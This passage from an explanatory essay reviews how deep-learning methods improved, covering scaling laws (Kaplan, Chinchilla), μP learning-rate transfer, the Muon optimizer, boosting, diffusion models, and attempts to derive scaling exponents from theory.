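The lesson is also little help in choosing between general methods. In 2017 the LSTM and the transformer were both general learning systems that could use more compute, and nothing in Sutton's essay would have identified the better one. The choice depends on how much each method gains from extra compute, which researchers have had to measure.

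### Kaplan, Chinchilla and a misleading law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models, based on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their results seemed to show how a developer should divide additional compute between making the model larger and training it on more text.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Kaplan's curves implied that N should grow as compute to the power of 0.73, and D as compute to the power of 0.27. A developer with 1,000 times the compute should therefore use about 155 times the parameters but only 6.5 times the text.

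Large models of the next two years broadly had this shape. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on a similar amount of text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of various sizes and concluded that parameters and text should grow equally as compute increases, each by about 32 times for 1,000 times the compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which used roughly the same compute as Gopher but had only 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent.

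Hoffmann's formula for the loss makes the mistake easy to see:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The first term is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. For Gopher, the second and third terms are about 0.05 and 0.25, so most of its avoidable loss came from a lack of text. For Chinchilla, they are about 0.08 and 0.16, which lowers the total loss from 1.99 to 1.94.

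Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to several details of the experiments. As Gundlach and colleagues summarise, the models were small, the parameter count left out the table that converts tokens into numbers, and every run used the same warm-up period, in which the learning rate gradually rises. The omitted table makes up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one.

The error in Kaplan's rule would have been hard to notice at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute a developer wastes by following it if Hoffmann's rule is correct. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules do almost equally well, but a developer following Kaplan's uses about 1.8 times as much compute as necessary at 10²¹ and about 7 times as much at 10²³. Kaplan's rule fitted the measurements but failed in the range where developers most wanted to use it. No deeper theory supported it,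 so they could check it only by running more experiments.

Hoffmann's law (the Chinchilla rule) minimises only the cost of training, but a company also pays each time somebody uses the model, and smaller models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that frontier models now train on up to 100 times as much text as the rule gives for their size.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

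In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and estimated that improvements in training methods had together cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Such a large reduction suggests a steady supply of discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which discoveries were responsible.

The first experiments were ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Moving the normalization step from after each layer to before it gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.87. A better rule for updating the model's parameters gave 1.67, and a newer way to represent word order gave 1.44. Together, the tested changes accounted for a gain of less than 10.

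The gains also overlapped. Multiplying all the separately measured gains, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, predicts that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, the transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which would probably run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine. An ablation has the same weakness, since it removes one part from a system whose other parts have developed around it. Combining published gains will therefore tend to exaggerate progress.

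That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cut a transformer's avoidable loss by about 19 per cent, but an LSTM's by only 14 per cent. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one target loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They call an improvement like this scale-dependent.

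Extended to the compute of 2023, their curves give a total gain of 3,360, which they divide as follows:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |

Since these gains multiply, the natural way to measure each one's share is by its logarithm. The first two changes, which depend on scale, multiply to about 1,300, or 10^3.12, and the total is about 10^3.53. They therefore account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain (3.12/3.53).

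These figures are very uncertain. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the curves extrapolate from there to tens of thousands of times more compute. If the difference between the two slopes is a quarter smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the data at small scale. The two scale-dependent changes make up most of the gain across that range. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, which may exaggerate the gap.

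Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, with a fixed gain of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later estimates, of 7 and 20, and in both the gain grows with compute.

Training data is the largest omission. Patel and Han combined model designs and public data sets from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per training run. Between 2019 and 2025, better data gave a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 from better model designs. The balance may differ in large models, which are less sensitive to poor text and depend more on design changes that keep training stable. Much of the improvement in data came from filters, including programs trained to predict which text will help a model. People found these filters by testing,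 as they did most of the changes to the models.

### What a small test can miss

If most progress came from a couple of scale-dependent changes, developers could keep measuring rapid progress without discovering anything new. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, assuming a fixed twofold gain over the latter. The past rate of improvement is therefore a poor guide to how often researchers find better methods.

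Saving compute by testing ideas on small models also becomes harder, because small tests may miss changes that would be valuable in large models. Forethought adds that large tests make good ideas easier to recognise, since with the compute of 2026 even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. A researcher with little compute needs better judgment to find the same improvement.

Small tests can still be informative. The transformer was already well ahead at the smallest scales, so a small test would have understated its advantage but not missed it. Testing at several sizes can also show whether a gap is growing, and Gundlach and colleagues did this in three days on eight graphics chips. But Kaplan and colleagues also extrapolated from a range of small models, and correcting their curves took two years and more than 400 new training runs.

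## Which methods have come from theory, and how much did they add?

Kaplan's misleading law shows that extrapolating from small models without a theory can go badly wrong. A good theory exists for one part of this problem, which is how to carry the learning rate and similar settings from a small network to a large one. Maximal update parametrization (μP) is a set of rules for doing this, and its inventors derived them mathematically before testing them on large models. Simon and colleagues count this kind of transfer among the practical benefits that theory has already brought, along with some new rules for updating a network's parameters. The best known of these is Muon, which several companies have used to train very large models.

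### Why the best learning rate changes with width

The width of a network is the number of units in each layer. Developers usually have to lower the learning rate when they make a network wider, and it is risky to guess by how much. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, trained conventional transformers of three widths, trying learning rates a factor of four apart:

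| Width | Best learning rate | Loss at the best rate | Loss at a rate of 1/64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1/64 | 3.71 | 3.71 |
| 512 | 1/256 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| 2,048 | 1/1,024 | 2.74 | 7.25 |

The learning rate that worked well for the narrowest network worked very badly for the widest one. The widest network might have done even better at a rate below 1/1,024, the lowest tested. A developer could try several rates on the large network, but would have to pay for a large training run for each one.

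Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain the shift with a network small enough to work out by hand. It has n units and two layers of weights, u and v. For an input x, it gives

output = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) × x

By convention, each u starts as a random number with a typical size of 1, and each v as one with a typical size of 1/√n. About half of the products are negative, so the products mostly cancel, and their sum is around 1 in size at any width.

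The first training step spoils this. The slope for each v is proportional to its partner u, and the reverse. With a learning rate of 1, each v becomes v + θu and each u becomes u + θv, where θ depends on the size of the network's error. When we multiply out the new output, the change to the v weights has added this term:

θ × (u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) × x

Squares are never negative, so they don't cancel, and their sum is about n. If θ is 0.1 and x is 1, one step moves the output by about 10 with 100 units and by about 1,000 with 10,000 units.

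Dividing the learning rate by n would fix that term but nearly stop the first layer of a wide network from learning. The change to the u weights adds θ × (v₁² + … + vₙ²), which is about θ at any width, and dividing the learning rate by n would shrink this to θ/n. The two layers therefore need different learning rates.

μP follows from requiring every layer's update to move the output by an amount that does not depend on width. In this example, each v starts at a typical size of 1/n, the learning rate for v is 1/n, and the learning rate for u is n. The two terms become θ × (1/n) × n and θ × n × (1/n). Both equal θ, however wide the network is.

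Similar reasoning gives rules for real networks. Most developers update parameters with Adam, which divides each slope by its own recent typical size. If they use Adam and make a network k times as wide, μP tells them to adjust the settings as follows:

| Part of the network | Typical size of starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | No change | No change |
| Middle layers | Divide by √k | Divide by k |
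| Output layer | Divide by k | Divide by k |

The theory also corrects how the original transformer scales its attention scores. The transformer divides them by the square root of the length of the query and key lists, which is right only before training. Training makes queries and keys resemble each other, so their products stop cancelling and the scores grow in proportion to the length itself. μP therefore divides by the length instead of its square root.

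### Tuning a small model for a large one

With μP, a developer can look for good settings on a narrow network and copy them to a wide one. The mathematical argument is that training approaches a definite limit as a μP network gets wider, so the best learning rate should stabilize too. Yang and colleagues argue that no other way of scaling the settings has this property.

Their argument doesn't show how wide the small network must be, but they found by experiment that about 256 units per layer was usually enough. A large network is worth training only if it performs better than the small one, so the method is useful only if the best settings stop changing long before the loss does as networks get wider. They showed that this happens but couldn't explain why.

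Yang and colleagues used μP to tune BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, by trying 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, whereas trying every combination on BERT-large would have taken 256 times as much. The settings they found gave a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the standard settings. When they copied settings from the small model without μP, training broke down.

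They also chose the settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters by tuning a model with 40 million, which took 7 per cent as much compute as the full training run. The larger model performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. The researchers admit that the comparison has flaws, so the settings may not explain the whole gain. The new model used a different kind of attention from the published one. When they retrained the model with the old settings, they meant to use the new kind of attention there too, but by mistake they didn't. They also trained the new model at higher numerical precision because it kept breaking down.

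A cleaner test on a translation model suggests that μP mainly makes tuning more reliable. The same budget allowed either five combinations of settings to be tried on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Over 25 repeats, the median translation score was 35.0 for direct tuning and 35.3 for μP. The 25th percentile was 33.6 for direct tuning but still 35.3 for μP. The default settings, which other people had presumably tuned heavily, scored 35.4, so μP saved a lot of work but did not improve on careful tuning.

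Lingle's independent tests mostly support the theory. Under μP, the same learning rate was the best of those he tried at all three widths, from 4.7 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and he reports success in most settings with models of up to 10 billion. But the best learning rate no longer carried over when he included the learned factors that many normalization layers use, even though he scaled the factors' own learning rate as the theory prescribes. A common form of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, also disrupted transfer from the smallest model. Transfer still worked when he ignored the rule about the starting size of the output weights. The derivation gave him a good set of rules, but he needed tests to learn which rules mattered and which components stopped them from working.

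Developers can also do this job with an empirical law. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found the best settings for 12 combinations of model size and data, and fitted curves to them. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the curves gave settings whose loss was within 0.003 of the best the researchers could find by direct search. They describe such curve fitting as common practice for large models. It requires careful tuning at several model sizes, but μP ideally requires it at only one.

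### Deriving Muon's update

For about a decade, the usual updating rule, or optimizer, for language models was Adam or AdamW, a version of Adam with a better form of weight decay. Both adjust each parameter separately. The optimizer Muon instead treats the weights of a layer as a single table, or matrix, and changes them together.

A middle layer multiplies a list of inputs by its matrix of weights to get a list of outputs. Muon's update is the change to that matrix that lowers the loss most without moving the output by more than a set amount. The limit is necessary because the slopes predict the change in loss accurately only for small changes to the weights. Solving for this update takes four steps.

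1. For a small change, the fall in the loss is roughly the sum, over all the weights, of each slope times the amount by which its weight goes down.
2. The limit is that no input of length 1 may move the output by more than η (the Greek letter eta), which acts as the learning rate. The furthest that a matrix can move any such input is its spectral norm, so the change must have a spectral norm of at most η.
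3. Any matrix splits into separate directions. Each one turns a particular pattern of inputs into a particular pattern of outputs, with a certain strength, its singular value.
4. If the change uses the same directions as the slopes, the fall in the loss is the sum over all directions of the slope's strength times the change's strength. The limit applies to each direction separately, so anything less than η in any direction wastes some of the possible fall. The best change has a strength of exactly η in every direction, however weak the slope is there.

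Setting all the strengths to the same value is called orthogonalization. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes the result as the matrix of this kind closest to the original slopes.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose four slopes are 2 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 2 in the second. This matrix has a strength of 3 when the two inputs are equal and 1 when they are opposite. If we scale each update so that the output can move by at most 1, the optimizers compare like this:

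| Update | First row lowered by | Second row lowered by | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the slopes | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Adam without its memory of past slopes | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3 |
| Muon | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 4 |

Adam doesn't move in the opposite-inputs direction here, because it gives all four weights the same change. Muon moves as far in that direction as in the stronger one. This may matter in real networks, where a few strong directions tend to dominate the slopes and obscure rarer patterns that the network also needs to learn.

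The calculation covers one small step with exact slopes. Real training takes many thousands of steps, each with slopes estimated from a limited batch of text, so the calculation does not predict how much faster a network will train.

### What Muon's designers found by trial

Finding the directions of a large matrix exactly would take too long at every training step. Muon uses a shortcut, the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. After scaling the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1, it repeatedly replaces each strength s with

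a × s + b × s³ + c × s⁵

With a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one round and 1.00 after two. A strength of 0.1 takes five rounds to reach 1.00.

Keller Jordan, who led Muon's development in 2024, tuned the three numbers by trial to make weak directions grow faster. With his values, the strengths range from about 0.7 to 1.3, yet training went just as well. So solving the mathematical problem exactly seems to matter less than boosting weak directions.

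Jordan and his collaborators settled several other choices by testing. Muon averages recent slopes before it orthogonalizes them, because averaging them afterwards worked less well. AdamW still handles the input and output layers. A theory of how different layers should change explains why the input layer needs AdamW, but the choice to use it for the output layer came purely from experiments. The scale of the learning rate also has no agreed derivation in practice. PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers three versions, including one that Jeremy Bernstein derived from a condition on the spectral norm, and uses Jordan's original by default.

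The derivation is older than Muon. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (2024) traces the idea to David Carlson and colleagues, who used this kind of update on neural networks in 2015. In 2022 Mark Tuddenham and colleagues also tried orthogonalizing the slopes, but found that a well-tuned older method did better. In September 2024, *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse) showed that Shampoo, a successful 2018 optimizer with a different motivation, makes the same update if it ignores past slopes. Jordan announced Muon the following month. The mathematics had been available for nine years, but no one had found a version fast and effective enough to replace AdamW.

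### How much faster is Muon?

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) claim in *Muon* that models trained with the Muon optimizer learn over 30 per cent more from the same amount of data. Researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI later claimed that Muon was about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Moonshot used a variant to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. The variant limits attention scores, which had grown dangerously large in earlier trials. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss, and DeepSeek-V4 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 also used Muon.

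These companies spend a great deal on training, so their choice of optimizer is some evidence in its favor. But it is not a controlled comparison, because a company has little reason to train a second trillion-parameter model with AdamW just to compare the results.

Wen and colleagues ran the most careful comparison so far, with 11 optimizers and models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They suspected that earlier studies had compared new optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW. Many of those studies had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3, and Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could make AdamW train a small model about twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore seem to double the speed of training without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

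To avoid this, they tuned every optimizer separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and cycled through the settings until no change did. Then they calculated how much more data AdamW would need to match each optimizer's final loss. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens to match the loss Muon reaches with 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

No optimizer achieved more than about 1.4. The advantage of Muon and similar optimizers shrank as models grew, from 1.3 or 1.4 at the smallest size to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, models trained with AdamW and Muon performed about equally well on ten standard tests, averaging 67.2 and 67.0 per cent. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters if the amount of training text follows Hoffmann's rule.

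The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grew with scale. If Muon's trend continues, a laboratory that tested it only on small models would overestimate it. But Kaplan's curves also fitted small models well, so the trend may not hold at 7 billion parameters, which is almost six times the largest size that Wen and colleagues trained. Moonshot and DeepSeek have presumably run tests on bigger models than that and still chose Muon. They may also value benefits that the speed-up doesn't measure, such as stable training or the ability to use larger batches, which lets more chips work at once.

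The comparison does support the theory in one respect, because the derivation led to the right family of optimizers. All the fastest ones, including Muon, Shampoo's descendant Soap and two others, treat weights as matrices. On the smaller models they were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, while no optimizer that adjusts each parameter separately averaged as much as 1.2 times as fast. Soap overtook Muon, though, when models were trained on eight or more times as much text as Hoffmann's rule gives.

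Rankings also depend on the hardware and on whether researchers compare optimizers by data used or by training time. In a similar 2025 comparison by Andrei Semenov and colleagues, two AdamW-type optimizers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mostly to smaller batches, which suit optimizers that average out noise. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in every small-scale comparison with equal data, but that AdamW did better on language for a given amount of training time. In those tests, Muon's own calculations took over half the training time. With large batches they take only a few per cent, because Muon does them once per batch.

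The advantage of a lower loss after the main stage of training may disappear in the next stage. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained models with Muon or AdamW, then fine-tuned them by training them further for particular tasks. When the initial training used more than a certain amount of text, the models that had started with AdamW performed better after fine-tuning. Larger models reached this point with fewer tokens per parameter. Developers now train on so much text that this could be a serious problem for Muon, though the result needs confirmation at the sizes that companies train.

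### Boosting

Boosting combines many poor classifiers into a good one, and it began as a purely theoretical question. In 1988 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a method that labels examples only slightly better than chance can always be turned into one that is almost perfect. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can. His proof contained a procedure, though an impractical one. In 1995 he and Yoav Freund produced a practical version, AdaBoost:

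1. Give every training example the same weight.
2. Train a simple classifier, and measure its error ε as the share of the total weight that it gets wrong.
3. Give this classifier a vote of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε). An error of 0.4 earns a vote of 0.20, and an error of 0.1 earns 1.10.
4. Increase the weights of the examples that it got wrong, reduce the others, and return to step 2. At the end, all the classifiers vote on each new example.

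Freund and Schapire proved that each round multiplies an upper limit on the training error by 2√(ε(1 − ε)), where ε is the error of that round's classifier. If every classifier has an error of 0.4, this factor is about 0.98, and the limit falls below one in 1,000 after about 340 rounds. If there are 1,000 training examples, the combined classifier then labels all of them correctly. The proof is close to an engineer's calculation for a bridge, since it guarantees a result before anyone runs the program.

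The guarantee covers only the training examples, and the theory predicted performance on new ones poorly. It suggested that too many rounds would increase the error on new examples, because each round makes the combined classifier more complicated. When Schapire and colleagues tested the method on printed letters, that error instead fell from 8.4 per cent after five rounds to 3.1 per cent after 1,000, although the training error had reached zero by the fifth. They proposed that the extra rounds helped by making the classifier's votes more decisive. Leo Breiman soon built a variant whose votes were more decisive but whose results were worse, so the explanation was at best incomplete.

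Experiments also showed that if some training labels are wrong, AdaBoost keeps raising the weight of those examples and learns the mistakes. Later versions of boosting added other refinements. Jerome Friedman, for example, shrank each classifier's contribution because tests showed that this helped. XGBoost, a later boosting program, was used in 17 of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015.

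### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate pictures, video and other data by removing noise step by step. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced them in 2015, taking the idea from non-equilibrium thermodynamics, the physics of processes such as a drop of ink spreading through water.

The training program takes a real picture, fades it slightly, adds a little random noise, and repeats this many times. If each step replaces 1 per cent of the picture's variance with noise, less than 1 per cent of the original contrast remains after 1,000 steps. A network then learns to undo one step at a time. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and applies what it learned repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

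Noise is hard to undo because many different pictures could have led to the same noisy one. The physics helps because, when the steps are small enough, each backward step follows a bell curve, as each forward step does. The network has to learn only where the curve should be centred and perhaps how wide it should be.

For five years the pictures were not good enough to compete with those from other methods. In 2020 Jonathan Ho and colleagues got much better results by changing what the network predicts and by departing from the derivation. The derivation gives errors different weights at different levels of noise, but they weighted all levels equally. On a standard set of small pictures, a measure of how far the generated pictures differ from real ones fell from 13.5 to 3.2. The original weighting was still better for compressing pictures, which is closer to what it was derived for.

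Another year of work passed before Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at OpenAI beat the best rival method on larger pictures. They chose the network's design through a long series of ablations and added a way to steer the results towards a chosen subject. The central idea came from physics, and perhaps nobody would have found it by random tinkering, but physics offered little guidance on how to design the network.

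### The order of theory and method

In all four cases, the main theoretical idea came before the version that people found useful. AdaBoost came five years after Schapire's proof, and good diffusion models came five years after the first ones. The order is less simple for Muon, because Shampoo worked well before Bernstein and Newhouse reinterpreted it, and their paper then helped Jordan simplify it.

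None of the derivations predicted how much better a system would perform on new data. μP came closest to a full derivation, since it predicted how the best learning rate changes with width. The conventional transformers in Lingle's table fit μP's rule for the middle layers, with the best rate falling fourfold each time the width grew fourfold. But the theory doesn't give the best learning rate for any particular network, so researchers still have to find it on a small network first.

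These examples are also some of the field's greatest theoretical successes, so they make theory look more reliable than it is. Sophia, another optimizer that Wen and colleagues tested, uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, an idea that goes back to Isaac Newton. Its inventors claimed to halve the compute needed for training, but Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up on models with fewer than 500 million parameters. It would have been hard to predict from the quality of the mathematics alone that Muon would do better.

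For language models, the direct gains from theory have been modest. Muon's measured speed-up of 1.1 to 1.4 times is similar to the gain from SwiGLU, which came from trial and error. μP probably matters more for self-improvement, because it reduces the compute that experiments need. A developer can tune a model of 6.7 billion parameters by testing settings on one with 40 million, instead of doing a full-size run for every combination. An AI system that derived more rules like this would still have to test its ideas, but it could do many more of the tests on small models.

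## Could there be a theory of deep learning good enough to replace most experiments?

μP and the derivation of Muon's update each cover one part of training. Simon and colleagues expect such pieces to grow into a general theory of how neural networks learn, which they call learning mechanics. They don't claim to have it yet. Besides conceding that most methods came from trial and error, they wrote in April 2026 that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

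Simon and colleagues take the name "learning mechanics" from physics. Statistical mechanics predicts the pressure of a gas without following every molecule, and learning mechanics would predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss, without following every parameter. It would describe what typically happens, mostly without giving worst-case guarantees. Legg's theorem is no obstacle to such a theory, because the theorem concerns success on every sequence up to some complexity. Simon and colleagues hope the theory will greatly reduce hyperparameter tuning and help developers design data sets.

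### Signs that a theory is emerging

They offer five kinds of evidence:

- Exact solutions for simplified networks. If the units pass on negative totals instead of replacing them with 0, a network computes only weighted sums of its inputs, but its weights still change in complicated ways during training. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for such networks under certain starting conditions. The networks learn the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, and so on. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.
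- Simpler behaviour in very large networks. As networks get wider, their training approaches one of two limits, depending on how the designer scales the output. Simon and colleagues repeat an earlier experiment on a network with 200 units. With the output multiplied by 30, the weights barely moved even though the loss fell. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and turned towards the patterns that mattered for the task. Smaller multipliers therefore help a network to learn new features of its data, and μP preserves this ability in wide networks.
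- Simple empirical laws. Sharpness measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes, in the direction where it changes fastest. When every step uses all the training data, sharpness typically rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then stays there. A short calculation explains the number. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − (learning rate × sharpness). With a learning rate of 0.02, a sharpness of 90 gives −0.8, so the parameter overshoots the bottom but ends up closer. A sharpness of 110 gives −1.2, so it overshoots further each time. Theorists understand fairly well why real networks hover at this boundary, but not why sharpness rises towards it in the first place.
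- Hyperparameters whose effects theorists can separate. μP does this for width. There is a similar rule for the batch size, the number of examples used in each step. If a developer doubles the batch size and the learning rate and takes half as many steps, basic training follows almost the same path. For optimizers like Adam, the theory recommends multiplying the learning rate by only √2, or about 1.41.
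- Similar behaviour in different systems. Diffusion models with different architectures can turn the same noise into almost identical pictures. The explanation presumably doesn't depend on details that vary between architectures, which makes a simple theory more likely. Claims that networks also resemble each other internally are less secure, because they depend on how researchers measure the resemblance.

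Of these, only the work on hyperparameters gives developers direct instructions. The other results mostly describe or explain what networks do. *Quick Paper Review*, an online response to the paper, makes this complaint at more length. It finds the case for some theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one, and reports that engineers who work on language models have not found academic theory helpful. It accepts μP as the notable exception, but objects that people could have found the same rules by experiment or from a toy model. The objection about toy models is weak, because a rule derived from a short calculation still comes from theory, and engineers would welcome more rules like it.

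### Objections and replies

Simon and colleagues also answer five objections, one of which is that competent people have looked for a theory for decades and would have found one by now if it existed. They reply that networks have worked well only recently, which gives theorists much more to observe; that the field has grown and attracted physicists and neuroscientists; and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This reply is fair, but it shows only that the past failure is weak evidence that no theory exists.

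Critics also say that theorists understand only systems much more primitive than a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of the whole model will take a long time. In the meantime, they expect "local theories" of small parts to be useful, as the rules for scaling hyperparameters already are.

People care about a model's high-level behaviour, and a theory of weights and slopes may be too fine-grained to capture it. One reply is that networks, like living things, need study at several levels. Learning mechanics would be the physics. Mechanistic interpretability, which looks for meaningful parts inside trained networks, would be the biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals would be the psychology. This answers the objection, but it also implies that many experiments would still be needed, since physics has never made drug trials unnecessary.

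They answer the objection that the field needs a theory of data, not of deep learning, by saying it needs both. A theory of natural data is one of the ten open problems they expect learning mechanics to solve in the next decade.

The last objection they consider is that there is no point in people trying to develop a theory, because AI will understand itself before they do. They answer that theory is already useful, that an AI working alone is unlikely to solve the whole problem suddenly, and that people will need a theory they can read in order to oversee AI systems.

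### Deriving a scaling exponent

The objection about data is the most serious, and scaling laws show why. In Hoffmann's law, the part of the loss due to limited text is proportional to 1/D^0.28, where D is the amount of training text, so ten times as much text cuts it by nearly half. If the exponent were 0.14, the cut would be only 28 per cent. A developer who could calculate the exponent from theory would know how much more text would help before paying for the training runs. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet predict the exponent reliably in realistic settings.

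One model shows how a calculation might go. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that knowledge comes in separate pieces, such as a fact or the ability to continue a sequence of numbers. A network either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful pieces first. The exponent then follows in four steps:

1. Rank the skills by how often they help to predict text. Suppose that the frequency is proportional to 1/k² for the skill with rank k, so that the tenth skill is useful a hundredth as often as the first.
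2. A missing skill adds to the loss in proportion to its frequency. Adding up 1/k² for every skill after the nth gives about 1/n. A network with 100 skills therefore has about a tenth as much avoidable loss as a network with ten.
3. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times as large learns ten times as many skills. The avoidable loss is then proportional to 1/N, an exponent of 1.
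4. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, the skill with rank 100 needs 100 times as much text as the skill with rank 10, because it comes up a hundredth as often. Cutting the avoidable loss to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as much text, an exponent of 0.5.

More generally, if the frequencies fall in proportion to 1/k^(1+α), the exponent is α for parameters and α/(1+α) for text.

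Michaud and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies they chose. Each subtask was to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The networks learned individual subtasks rather suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the total loss fell smoothly at about the predicted rate.

Researchers can't set the skill frequencies in real text. For a family of language models, Michaud and colleagues found that loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. This implies that the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to 1/k^1.083. To check this, they took 10,000 predictions by a small model and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same skill. The size of the kth largest group was roughly proportional to 1/k^1.24. They put the uncertainty in this exponent at 0.2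 or more, so the two figures are compatible.

But the check would be useless as a forecast, because if α could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, making a model ten times as large could cut its loss by anywhere from 9 to 64 per cent. The measured exponent gives a cut of 17 per cent. Finding the groups also required trained models.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the quantization model's power law for skill frequencies from a model of how data points cluster, but suggests that networks learn many skills gradually in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

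### Two theories of the exponent for real text

A more recent derivation starts from properties of text that researchers can measure. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, reason as follows:

1. Tokens that are close together tell us more about each other than distant ones do. The strength of the connection between tokens n places apart falls in proportion to 1/n^β.
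2. A sample of text also contains chance coincidences, whose typical size is proportional to 1/√D. Four times as much text halves them. A model can learn to use a connection only if it stands out from the coincidences, so the longest usable distance grows in proportion to D^(1/(2β)).
3. More context makes the next token easier to predict. The avoidable uncertainty falls in proportion to 1/n^γ.
4. Putting the longest usable distance into step 3 makes the avoidable loss proportional to 1/D^(γ/(2β)).

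They measured a β of 0.88 and a γ of 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models. The exponent is therefore 0.325 ÷ 1.76, or 0.185. Ten times as much text should let a model use 3.7 times as much context and cut its avoidable loss by 35 per cent. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141 and the predicted cut is 28 per cent. They also trained small transformers, whose losses agreed well with both predictions.

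This result is impressive because Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust the formula to fit the losses. Unlike the strength of steel, though, its two inputs, β and γ, differ from one kind of text to another. They could find β by counting pairs of tokens, but this didn't work for γ, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length and most long ones never recur. Instead, they trained language models and measured how the loss fell with more context. One well-trained model per data set seems to be enough, which still takes much less compute than a full series of scaling runs.

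The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of any context that is long enough to help and short enough to learn from. This assumption held in the experiments, but the usable context there was only a few tens of tokens. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

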